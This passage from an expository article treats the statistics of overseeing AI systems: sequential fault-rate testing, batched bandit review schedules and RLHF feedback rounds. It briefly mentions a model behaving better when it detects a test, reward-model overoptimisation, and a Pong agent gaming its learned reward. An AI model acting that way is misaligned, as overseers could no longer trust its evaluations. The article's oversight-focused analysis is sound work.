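| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

The risk grows more slowly when each test includes the earlier data, because the tests then overlap and their results tend to agree. Whether or not the earlier data is included, the risk approaches certainty if testing continues forever.

Early results are particularly unstable. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) simulates a trial of a treatment that had no effect. When each group had 143 patients, 45 had recovered in one and 29 in the other, a difference that is significant at the 5% level. At the end of the trial, when the groups were much larger, the same difference of 16 patients would have been well within the range of chance.

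### Limits for a planned series of reviews

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, since they want to stop a trial early if a treatment clearly works or does harm. Their usual solution is a group sequential design. Applied to an AI system, it has four steps:

1. Before the first review, the company fixes the number of reviews, the total risk of a false alarm and the largest sample it is willing to read.
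2. At each review it adds the new outputs to all the earlier ones and calculates the change in the fault rate.
3. It divides this change by its standard error, the typical size of chance fluctuations in a sample that large. The result is called Z.
4. If Z exceeds the limit for that review, the company raises the alarm and stops. Otherwise it continues to the next review.

A single test at the 5% level uses a limit of 1.96 in either direction. For a series, the limits have to be higher, and statisticians choose them so that the chance of ever exceeding one by accident is 5% in total. Many sets of limits meet this condition. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same limit every time in 1977. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits in 1979 that start very high and then fall. Zhang, in *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, gives both sets for five reviews:

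| Review | Pocock limit for Z | Equivalent level | O'Brien–Fleming limit for Z | Equivalent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The O'Brien–Fleming limit at review j is 4.56/√j. This is equivalent to a fixed threshold for the total evidence gathered since the start, so a small early sample can reach it only if the change is very large.

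Both designs may need more data than a single test. If a single test needs 1,000 outputs to have a 90% chance of finding a given deterioration, five reviews need up to 1,030 in total with O'Brien–Fleming limits and up to 1,210 with Pocock limits. If the deterioration is real, the company can usually stop early, and on average it reads 750 outputs with O'Brien–Fleming limits and 680 with Pocock limits. If nothing has changed, it nearly always has to read the full sample.

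The difference in sample size also appears in real trials. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, as if its planners had used each approach with three analyses. The O'Brien–Fleming version needed 702 patients and the Pocock version 838. The Pocock version would have stopped at the second analysis because the treatment was too unlikely to succeed, whereas the O'Brien–Fleming version would have continued.

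Most trials use limits of the O'Brien–Fleming type, because early data are often unreliable while staff are still learning the procedures, and because the last limit is close to the 1.96 used for a single test. With Pocock's limits, a trial could end at Z = 2.2 and have to report no significant effect, although a single test would have found one. According to the University of Washington lecture, Pocock recommends against his own method.

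### Reviews at irregular times

These limits assume a fixed number of evenly spaced reviews. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets replaced them with limits calculated at each review. The company decides in advance how much of its 5% false-alarm risk it may use by the time it has collected a given fraction of the data. At each review it checks what fraction it has and calculates the limit from the amount of risk it may use by that point.

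The lecture's example is a trial that planned to run until 200 deaths, with a budget that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's method. The first analysis came after 58 deaths, or 29% of the data. By then the researchers could have used only about 0.1% of the budget, so the limit was 4.00. By 110 deaths they could have used 10%, and the limit fell to 2.81. The last limit was 1.97. A budget that imitates Pocock's method would have released about 40% at the first analysis.

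This works for a company whose reviews slip by a week or two, but not for off-cycle reviews, because the results so far must not influence the timing of the next test. *Sequential Analysis* warns that the risk of a false alarm can rise above 5% if they do. A company that sees a worrying Z of 2.3 and holds an extra review a week later breaks this rule, even though the extra review may be sensible.

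The methods also assume that the thing under test stays the same. A drug does, but a developer may update its model between reviews. The combined data then describe two different systems, and good results from the old version can hide worse results from the new one. The developer can start a new series with each version, but each series has its own 5% risk of a false alarm.

Stopping early also makes problems look worse than they are, because a review is most likely to exceed its limit when chance has exaggerated the change. In a simulation from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a treatment had a true effect of 0.35, but the estimated effect averaged 0.53 in the trials that found a significant effect. A company that has raised an alarm should therefore measure the fault rate again on new outputs before deciding how serious the problem is.

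### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Newer methods based on e-values let a company look at the data whenever it likes and stop for any reason. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing is wrong. It works like a bet against the claim that the system is fine. The company starts with $1 and bets at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the company can't expect to make money, and the chance that its dollar will *ever* grow to $20 is at most one in 20. Raising an alarm only at $20 therefore keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, no matter how often or when the company checks.

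Suppose a company accepts a fault rate of 1% and wants to notice a rise to 3%. It starts with a stake of 1 and checks randomly chosen outputs. For each output, it multiplies the stake by the probability of that result at a 3% fault rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate. The factor is 0.03/0.01 = 3 for a faulty output and 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, for a sound one. If the true rate is 1%, these factors average exactly 1. After 200 outputs with six faults, the stake is about 14, short of the 20 needed to signal a rise. With seven faults it would be 43. If the true rate is 3%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 230 outputs.

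*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this bet is equivalent to a version of the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. Wald first described his method in a 1943 report, which the American authorities restricted because they thought the method useful enough to keep from the enemy.

The freedom to stop at any time has a drawback, which is that a bet designed for a 3% rate works badly for smaller changes. At a true rate of 2%, it takes about 1,500 outputs to reach 20, and at 1.5% the stake tends to shrink, so the company will probably never notice the change. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that an average of e-values is also an e-value, so the company can protect itself by dividing its dollar among several bets, each designed for a different rate. If only one of four equal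 bets succeeds, however, it has to multiply its stake by 80 before the total reaches 20.

A long period with few faults also delays the alarm. At a fault rate of 1%, the stake typically falls from one dollar to about $0.0001 after 1,000 outputs. If the rate then rises to 3%, the alarm takes about 930 more outputs, four times as many as from a fresh start. The company can reset the stake to one dollar for each new model version, but the 5% guarantee then applies to each version separately.

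E-values also need care when results arrive late. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) finds that simply multiplying them does not work for forecasts made more than one period ahead. The same problem could arise with AI faults found only weeks after the output.

Researchers have begun to use these methods in AI evaluation, so far mainly to save effort. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes a way to estimate a new model's accuracy on a large set of questions without asking all of them. After each answer, the evaluator calculates a range for the accuracy. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, all the ranges contain the true value, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough. The method also uses earlier models' answers to choose the most informative questions, but in this preliminary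 work, picking questions at random sometimes did better.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) applies e-values to choosing a model's settings after training. Developers who use early results to decide which settings to test further can't rely on ordinary significance tests, whose guarantees fail when earlier results determine when to stop. This selection takes place within a single evaluation. Monitoring a deployed system for months is harder, since the fault rate can change during that time.

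### False alarms against delay

Strict limits reduce false alarms but delay detection. Suppose a company tests a new sample every 30 days and raises an alarm only if the results seem to have got worse. Suppose also that a lasting deterioration shifts the result by two standard errors.

| Level of each test | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for the real deterioration |
|---|---|---|
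| 5% | 20 reviews (1.6 years) | 32 days |
| 1% | 100 reviews (8 years) | 66 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 reviews (82 years) | 203 days |

The right choice depends on what an alarm leads to. If two people just spend a day looking at the logs, one false alarm every 20 months is worth accepting to find real problems within a month. If an alarm means withdrawing a product, the company may want a stricter level.

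The limits that medical researchers prefer for proving a benefit can detect harm too slowly. In the five-review example, even a deterioration twice as large as the company planned for has a 5% chance of exceeding the O'Brien–Fleming limit at the first review, compared with 78% for Pocock's limit.

Delay in acting on signs of harm can expose people to more of it, as happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs for irregular heartbeat. When the trial's monitoring board first looked at the data in September 1988, 19 patients in one group had died suddenly or suffered cardiac arrest, compared with three in the other. The difference exceeded the limit for harm implied by the board's plan, but that limit was not yet in force. The board, which had chosen not to know which group received the drugs, let the trial continue. By its next meeting seven months later, the numbers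 had risen to 35 and 13, and the group with more cases was the one taking the drugs. The University of Washington lecture concludes that it may make sense to require less evidence for harm than for benefit. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could tighten its supervision on moderate evidence of a problem and relax it only on strong evidence of safety.

A company can also reduce the trade-off by collecting more data. If it quadruples its monthly sample, the same deterioration shifts the result by four standard errors, and even a test at the 0.1% level detects it in about 22 days on average. A method that needs less data is to draw a new sample of the usual size whenever the first exceeds the 5% limit, and to raise the alarm only if both exceed it. False alarms then occur once in 400 reviews, and the average delay is 58 days plus the time needed to read the second sample. With a single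 sample and a limit strict enough for the same false-alarm rate, the average delay would be 128 days.

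## How much can be learned from a few rounds of feedback

A company that finds its agent making too many mistakes has to decide what to change. It might have two configurations, with different instructions and permissions, and not know which works better for real customers. The only way to find out is to use both, and every customer who gets the worse one is served less well. If the company sees the results only at checkpoints, it must also decide how much to try before each review.

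Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and wants to win as much as possible while finding out which is best. In general, an overseer makes T decisions, each time choosing one of K options. The regret is the total loss from not choosing the best option every time. Suppose that configuration A resolves 60% of requests and configuration B resolves 50%. Each request sent to B then means 0.1 fewer resolved requests on average. If the company splits a million requests equally and never adjusts the split, its regret is 50,000 resolved requests.

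A round is a stretch of decisions made under one fixed plan, after which the overseer sees all the results at once. The grid is the set of times at which rounds end. With M rounds, the overseer can change the plan M − 1 times, because no decisions remain after the last round. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, call a grid static if the overseer fixes it before starting, and adaptive if the overseer uses earlier results to choose when the next round ends.

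### Explore, then commit

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, had clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat patients in groups and can't wait for each result before treating the next patient. Their procedure for two options, explore-then-commit, works as follows:

1. In the first round, use both options equally often.
2. At the review, calculate each option's average result and a margin of error around it. If the two ranges don't overlap, use the better option for all remaining decisions.
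3. If they do overlap, use both options equally often in the next round too, and compare again.
4. At the last review, choose the option with the higher average, however small the difference. More testing would be pointless, because nobody could use what it revealed.

For an option tried s times, the margin of error is 2√(2 log(T/s)/s), where log is the natural logarithm. This formula allows for results that vary over a range of 2. If each result is 0 or 1, half the margin is enough.

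Suppose the company plans three rounds for its million requests, with reviews after about 2,700 and 139,000 requests. By the first review it has tried each configuration about 1,340 times. The margin is then 10 percentage points, so the company can choose only if the averages differ by at least 20 points, which almost never happens when the true difference is 10. It keeps splitting its requests until the second review, when it almost certainly picks A. By then B has handled about 69,500 requests and resolved about 6,950 fewer than A would have.

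An ordinary significance test would usually have been enough to decide at the first review, with a loss of about 130, because a difference of 10 points is by then about five standard errors. The procedure is stricter because a wrong commitment lasts until the end, which here would mean losing almost 100,000. The proof also relies on this strictness, but practitioners can relax it. The threshold Gao and colleagues need for their proof is about three and a half times as high as the one they used in their experiments.

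### When to hold the reviews

After t decisions, an overseer can distinguish two options only if their averages differ by more than about 1/√t. If the difference is smaller, the overseer may use the worse option throughout the next round and lose that amount on each decision. If reviews take place after t₁, t₂, … decisions, the possible loss in round m is therefore about tₘ/√(tₘ₋₁). In the first round the overseer has no feedback yet, so the loss can be as large as t₁.

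A schedule that keeps the worst case small makes these losses equal, since otherwise moving a review would reduce the largest of them. If a is the common value, then

t1 = a, tm = a·√t(m−1)

and the last round has to end at T, which gives

a = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

The worst-case regret is also a, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and Perchet and colleagues proved that no procedure with M rounds can improve on this rate. The table gives the figures for a million decisions and compares them with those for rounds of equal length.

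| Rounds | Reviews after about | Worst-case regret (order) | With equal rounds (order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 and 139,000 | 2,700 | 333,000 |
| 4 | 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 | 1,600 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 1,250, 44,000, 263,000 and 640,000 | 1,250 | 200,000 |
| Unlimited | every decision | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even with unlimited rounds of feedback, regret is still of order 1,000. If the options differ by 0.001 per decision, it takes about a million decisions to detect the difference, and choosing the worse option throughout adds up to a regret of 1,000.

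Equal rounds do badly because the first one is too long. If one option always works and the other never does, a few dozen trials would be enough to show it, but the company would keep using both for the first third of its requests. It would need about 370 equal rounds to match the worst-case result of three well-placed rounds. Later rounds can be much longer because any difference not yet detected must be small, so each use of the worse option does little harm.

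The advantage shrinks when the options can't differ by much. For the company's two configurations, which are 10 points apart, three equal rounds would take about 16,700 requests, compared with 6,950 under the growing schedule. In *The Impact of Batch Learning in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Provodin, Gajane and colleagues (2022) study the case where the overseer can't choose the round length. They find that batching multiplies the regret by the round length, compared with learning after every decision.

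### How many rounds are enough

Gao and colleagues extended these results to any number of options. At each review, their procedure drops every option that is clearly worse than the best one, then uses the rest equally often in the next round. They proved that on the order of log log T rounds are both necessary and sufficient to achieve the best worst-case regret rate over T decisions. This means about four rounds for a million decisions, and squaring that number to a trillion adds only one more round. The required number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of options, but the worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of options, so it is about four times as large with 32 configurations as with two.

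An overseer may care less about the worst case than about doing as well as possible on the problem at hand. With unlimited rounds, the regret over T decisions for two options that differ by Δ is of order log(T)/Δ, or about 140 for a difference of 10 points and a million decisions. Getting within a constant factor of this for every Δ takes many more rounds than the worst case does. On the order of log T rounds are enough, where log T is about 14 for a million decisions, and at least log T/log log T are necessary. The reviews are spaced geometrically, so with M rounds, each review comes after T^(1/M) times as many decisions as the one before. With three rounds and a million decisions, the reviews come after 100 and 10,000 decisions.

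The better of the two three-round grids depends on how much the configurations differ. If they differ by 10 points, the company loses about 500 requests on the geometric grid, because it commits after 10,000 requests instead of 139,000. If they differ by one point, 10,000 requests are too few to be sure which configuration is better. The company picks the wrong one about 16% of the time and loses about 1,600 requests on average, compared with 700 on the other grid.

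Simulations support the claim that a few rounds suffice. Perchet and colleagues compared their procedure with UCB2, an established method that reviews its results often. With normally distributed results and 10,000 to 40,000 decisions, five rounds on the worst-case grid gave lower regret than UCB2, which used roughly 50 rounds. UCB2 did better in most other settings, but its extra rounds can be impractical. In a medical study that checks patients after six months, UCB2 could need 56 rounds and take 28 years, while the few-round procedure would take a year and a half. Gao and colleagues simulated 50,000 decisions among three options, with normally distributed results averaging 0.6 for the best option and 0.5 for the other two. Four rounds performed nearly as well as a method that learned after every decision.

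### Fixed, adaptive and imposed dates

Choosing each review date after seeing the latest results helps surprisingly little with this problem. Gao and colleagues proved that it can reduce the worst-case regret by at most a factor of order M², because the overseer must still set the next date before the round begins. If the options look equal so far, the overseer learns only that any difference is small, which they could have worked out in advance from the number of trials.

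For three rounds, a gain of M² would be a factor of nine, which would be well worth having, but Gao and colleagues don't know whether any procedure can achieve it. Adapting the rounds does help on particular problems. In *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019), the length of a round depends on how many options remain. This improves the bound that Gao and colleagues gave for a static grid, in some cases by a factor as large as the number of options.

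Often someone else, such as a regulator or an outside evaluator, sets the dates. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, measure the difficulty of such a schedule by dividing the length of each round by the number of decisions before it and taking the largest ratio. For the first round, the ratio is the length itself. Their worst-case bound grows with the square root of the largest ratio. If a company has made 50,000 decisions and the next review comes after another 200,000, the ratio for that round is 4. If that is the largest ratio, the bound is twice as high as it would be with a largest ratio of 1.

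The measure is too pessimistic for schedules with very few rounds. For the three-round grid above, it gives a bound of about 73,000, while the true value is on the order of a few thousand. It is more useful for long series of reviews, where it supports the rule that, after a short first round, no round should be much longer than all the earlier ones combined.

### What reviewers have to remember

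These results assume that the overseer remembers everything from earlier rounds. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) limits what the overseer can carry from one round to the next to W bits. A small memory does little harm if the overseer learns after every decision, and having few rounds does little harm if memory is unlimited. But with both limits, the overseer needs at least on the order of K/W rounds to stay near the best worst-case regret, even on an adaptive grid.

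The proof uses problems in which half of the K options succeed 50% of the time and the rest never succeed. The overseer has to avoid the bad options, since each use of one gives up a 50% chance of success. But it also has to try every good option many times, because any of them might be slightly better than the others. Doing both requires knowing which options are good, which takes a number of bits proportional to K. Only W bits can pass from one round to the next, so B rounds can pass on at most B × W bits, and B must be at least of order K/W.

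With 1,000 configurations and a memory of 20 bits, enough to store a single number up to a million, this comes to about 50 rounds instead of four, ignoring constant factors. Huang and colleagues describe a procedure that nearly achieves the minimum. It stores the best option so far and compares it with a small group of other options, then moves on to the next group.

The theorem is not a practical forecast, because for 1,000 options its formal version requires a horizon of around 500 quadrillion decisions, even if its unspecified constants are as small as 1. But the argument about what information passes from one review to the next doesn't depend on such numbers. If reviewers record only that a configuration passed or failed, a later team can't combine their evidence with its own and has to repeat much of the work. Recording the number of trials and successes for each configuration avoids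 this, and takes only about five kilobytes for 1,000 configurations.

### When the best option depends on the task

One configuration may be better for refunds and another for technical questions. In a contextual bandit, each decision comes with a description of the task, and the overseer has to learn which option suits which description. The linear version describes each option for a given task by d numbers and assumes that the expected result is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. Because all options share these weights, trying one gives information about the others.

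If tasks arrive at random from a stable source, this extra complexity hardly increases the number of rounds. Ruan, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design*, proved that on the order of log log T rounds are again enough. In their procedure, each round needs careful planning because using every option equally often may leave some of the weights poorly measured.

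Without the weighted-sum assumption, the overseer can only assume that similar tasks have similar results. According to *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2024), about log log T rounds are still enough, but the overseer has to change the task categories along the way. An overseer who learns after every decision can use the same categories throughout without loss, while one with few rounds should start with broad categories and divide them more finely as data accumulates.

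It also helps to know how hard the problem is, meaning how often the best two options are nearly equal. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) calculates how much not knowing this increases regret. With fewer than about log log T rounds, it can multiply regret by a factor that grows as a power of T. With more rounds than that, the extra regret disappears.

In such problems the number of features often matters more than the number of rounds. The method in *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (Arya, 2025) estimates an option's result from the most similar earlier tasks. With ten features, a million decisions and the most favourable difficulty the theorem allows, Arya's formula gives a regret of order 139,000 for two rounds, 105,000 for three and 100,000 for unlimited rounds. The overseer learns so slowly from each result that seeing it sooner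 hardly helps, and would gain more from a shorter list of relevant features.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because each action changes the situation for the next one. An agent that deletes a file now can't read it later. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies how many rounds a learner needs to estimate how well a given policy works, or to find the best one. The learner can collect an amount of data that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's dimension d. Researchers already knew that a single round is not enough. The paper proves that the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to log log d, so no fixed number suffices for problems of every size.

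This growth is very slow, and going from a thousand dimensions to a million adds only about one round. But this is a lower bound, so the true requirement may be higher. In a bandit problem, having too few rounds raises the regret, whereas here no polynomial amount of data can make up for a missing round. Two smaller tests of an agent may therefore answer questions that one very large test would leave open, because the overseer can use the second to investigate anything unexpected in the first.

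### When conditions change

An AI system in use is rarely as stable as these theorems require. Developers update models, and customers start to ask for different things. The growing schedule is particularly vulnerable to such changes because its later rounds are long. With three rounds and a million decisions, nobody looks at the results of the last 861,000 decisions until the round ends. If the chosen configuration becomes 10 points worse than the other after 200,000 decisions, the company loses 80,000 resolved requests. With a review every 10,000 decisions, it would lose at most about 1,000 before a review showed the drop.

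Even frequent reviews can't show that an update has improved a rejected configuration if nobody uses it any more, because the results of the chosen one look the same as before. To notice the improvement, the company has to keep sending a small share of requests to the rejected configuration. If that share is 1% and the rejected configuration's resolution rate is 10 percentage points lower, the company resolves about 1,000 fewer requests per million.

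*Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (2026) deals with conditions that drift over time. It divides the decisions into batches and treats conditions within a batch as fixed. The bound on the total loss contains a term proportional to the batch length multiplied by the total amount of change. Shorter batches reduce this term but leave less data for each estimate. The best batch length therefore falls as change gets faster, and an overseer can't calculate it without an estimate of the speed of change.

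### When an adversary chooses the conditions

In the worst case, an adversary sets the results of every option at every moment. The overseer's regret is how far it falls short of the best single option over the whole period. Esfandiari and colleagues proved that with T decisions and B rounds, any procedure has a regret of at least order T/B, because the results can change just as a round begins and the overseer can't react until it ends. For a million decisions, three rounds give a regret of at least about 333,000, compared with 2,700 under stable conditions. With two options, the overseer needs at least about 700 rounds to achieve the best possible rate.

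Rounds of growing length are also the wrong choice here. Qiao and Wu show that regret is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared round lengths, apart from factors that depend on the number of options. For a given number of rounds, that square root is smallest when the rounds are equal. It is about 577,000 for three equal rounds, compared with about 872,000 for the three-round schedule that is best under stable conditions. A hundred equal rounds would reduce it to 100,000. An overseer who doesn't know the future review dates can achieve the same rate as one who does.

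A company that expects stable conditions should therefore review early and then less and less often, while one that expects hostile or unpredictable changes should keep its intervals short and even. Most AI systems probably face conditions somewhere in between. An adversary doesn't usually determine their results, but attackers look for whatever the current safeguards miss, and they can change methods the day after a review.

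An adversary may also control only the tasks, picking the situations in which the agent has to act while results still follow a fixed weighted sum of features. Ruan and colleagues compare two kinds of overseer for this case. One sees results only at the end of each round and needs at least about √T rounds for T decisions, or 1,000 for a million. The other sees every result immediately but can change the policy only a limited number of times, whenever it chooses. With d features, about d × log T changes are enough, or around 140 for ten features and a million decisions.

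When an adversary chooses the tasks, an overseer who monitors continuously but rarely intervenes has an advantage over one who sees results only at checkpoints. The adversary can wait until a round begins and then send many tasks of a kind that earlier rounds revealed little about. The overseer who monitors continuously notices this and changes the policy, while the other keeps a poor policy until the next checkpoint. If the tasks are instead drawn at random from a stable source, this advantage nearly disappears, because for T tasks the first overseer needs only about log log T policy changes and the other needs only about log log T rounds.

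### Missing and false results

The theorems assume that the overseer sees the result of every decision, but reviewers who read logs see only a sample. If they read one result in a hundred, the smallest difference they can detect after a given number of decisions is ten times as large. With three rounds, the worst-case regret is then of order 19,300 instead of 2,700, and the reviews come after about 19,300 and 268,000 decisions. The company loses about seven times as much, but its reviewers need to read only about 2,700 results before the final choice. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how expensive it is to read each result and how much a wrong decision matters.

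False results are a more serious problem. A customer may report that a request was resolved when it was not, or a model may behave better when it detects a test. Procedures with few rounds are easy to mislead because so much depends on each review. In the three-round example, B truly resolves 50% of requests, but if it appeared to resolve slightly over 80% in the first round, the company would commit to it permanently. About 400 false successes among B's first 1,340 requests would be enough to cause this, and the company would resolve almost 100,000 fewer requests afterwards.

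Some procedures limit this damage. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) gives bounds for procedures that learn after every decision, and in these bounds false results add a loss proportional to their total amount. One bound is d√T + √d × C, where d is the number of features, T the number of decisions and C the total falsification. With ten features and a million decisions, the first term is 10,000, and 1,000 completely false results would add about 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Theory that covers both false results and few rounds is recent. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) extended a robust procedure to feedback that arrives in rounds, and reported no earlier work on that problem for results that are otherwise random and stable.

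The harm from false results also depends on which ones are false. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) considers an adversary who sees each choice before deciding whether to falsify the result. Such an adversary can focus on options that the overseer rarely tries, where each result has the most influence. A company that keeps 1% of its requests on a rejected configuration should therefore check the results of those requests more carefully than the others.

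### Options that are too dangerous to try

Every procedure described here learns by trying options that may be bad. This is acceptable when a mistake leaves one request unresolved, because the losses are small and add up slowly, but not when a configuration might delete a customer's database. The first trial could then do more harm than all the regret in the table, and as with other irreversible harm, a review after the round would come too late. The theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that no single result can be very bad.

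Arya's theorem explicitly relies on a related assumption, that every kind of task keeps turning up with at least some minimum frequency, so the overseer gets enough examples of each. But an agent may meet the situations that matter most for safety only once in a million tasks, and a few rounds of ordinary use will contain one or none of them. A company can use these procedures to choose between instructions for handling refunds. Before it compares configurations this way, it has to use controls and separate tests to rule out those that could do serious damage, and create the rare situations on purpose in a sandbox.

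## Training on human feedback collected in rounds

Instead of choosing between finished configurations, a developer can use people's judgements to retrain the model itself. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each round has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
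3. The developer trains the main model to write answers that get high scores.

In the usual formula, the reward model predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(B's score − A's score)). The probability is 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and 88% if it scores two points higher.

People see the model's answers only in the first step. In the third step, the model may write hundreds of thousands of answers that only the reward model scores. The developer can then start another round, in which people compare answers from the newly trained model. However, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations collect preferences only once. In those implementations, the only human checkpoint comes before training begins.

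In a bandit problem with stable conditions, an overseer who commits to a poor option loses the same amount on every decision until the next review. In RLHF, that loss can grow during the round, because training keeps moving the model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### Why quality falls during a long round

A reward model is most reliable for answers similar to those that people compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If the longer answer was always better in the comparisons, the reward model may score longer answers higher in general. Training then makes answers longer than any that people have judged, and the scores keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, a problem researchers call overoptimisation.

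Using human judges would have been too expensive, so the three researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its judgements as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained much smaller reward models on these labels, and then trained a language model against the small ones. At any point they could compare a small model's score with the large model's.

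They measured how far training had moved the language model by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is a standard measure of how much the probabilities of a model's outputs differ from those of the starting model. The improvement in true quality followed the curve

R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero shows that quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It is back at its starting level at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far. With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the improvement peaks at 1.5 when d is 7.4, falls to 0.9 at twice that distance and reaches zero at d = 20. In these experiments d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so training for 2.7 times too long would undo the whole improvement. The small reward model's own score gives no warning, because it goes on rising.

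Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on people's choices, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits their results well. A quadratic curve in d fits about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the overall rise and fall.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduce overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models in the 2022 experiments hardly did better than guessing. More data helped beyond that point, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the experiments produced no explicit formula for how much. A developer with a budget for 20,000 comparisons therefore can't calculate from these results whether to collect them in two large rounds or eight small ones.

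### Feedback before and during training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed the advantage of spreading feedback over training in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people compare video clips one to two seconds long. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, using a program in place of the people. The reward model then captured only part of the real aim. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

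In the normal procedure, people made fewer comparisons per training step as training went on. The rate halved each time the number of steps doubled, so each doubling of the training time got the same number of comparisons. Feedback was concentrated at the start, as in the best schedules for stable bandit problems, but it never stopped, because the agent kept reaching situations that nobody had judged. One simulated robot made irregular progress because a contractor had departed from the usual labelling schedule.

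Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to a language model at Anthropic. About once a week, they had crowdworkers talk to the newest models, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and assistants. To check that the improvement did not simply come from more data, they trained two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first assistant's comparisons all came from early models, while the second's came in equal parts from early models, models whose answers a reward model had pre-selected, and the weekly updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. This shows that the choice of answers people review matters, but it does not isolate the effect of weekly updates, because a third of the second assistant's data came from the pre-selected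 answers.

Later comparisons were also harder to learn from. The final reward model predicted people's choices correctly 74% of the time for answers from the early models, but only 67% for answers from the weekly updated ones.

The largest recent comparison is from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 choices in four ways:

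- They collected all the choices before training.
- They retrained after every 25,600 choices, which makes about eight rounds.
- They updated the model after every 64 choices.
- They did the same but asked about the pairs of answers for which the reward model's predictions were most uncertain.

All three methods that used feedback during training did much better than the first. The last one needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match 200,000 collected in advance. This tenfold reduction comes from asking better questions as well as from collecting feedback during training. The researchers also project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but that requires extending the curve for advance collection to a billion choices, 5,000 times more than they used.

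A simulator based on a larger language model made all the choices, and it responds immediately. With real people, a developer who wanted to update after every 64 choices would have to keep reviewers on call throughout training or pause training to wait for them.

Rounds may not have to be that short. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often an 8-billion-parameter model supplied new answers for its own training. The table gives the model's accuracy on a mathematics test and the share of comparisons it won on an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4.

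| Source of the training answers | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Starting model only | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| Updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Updated every 5 steps | – | 78.7% |
| Updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Almost all of the benefit came from updating at all, rather than from updating often. But in this experiment, either a fixed reward model or a program that checked the mathematics judged the new answers throughout, so the results don't show how often people need to give new judgements.

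Training on fresh answers can even do harm if the judge scores them unreliably. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of training in languages other than English, a model trained on a fixed set of answers improved by about 0.6 points on Danish tasks and kept the gain. When the same model trained on its own latest answers, scored by a separate reward model, its score stayed within 0.2 points of where it started. For the fixed set, the reward model scored only answers written before training, while the other method relied on its scores for answers the model wrote as training changed it.

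### What additional rounds achieve

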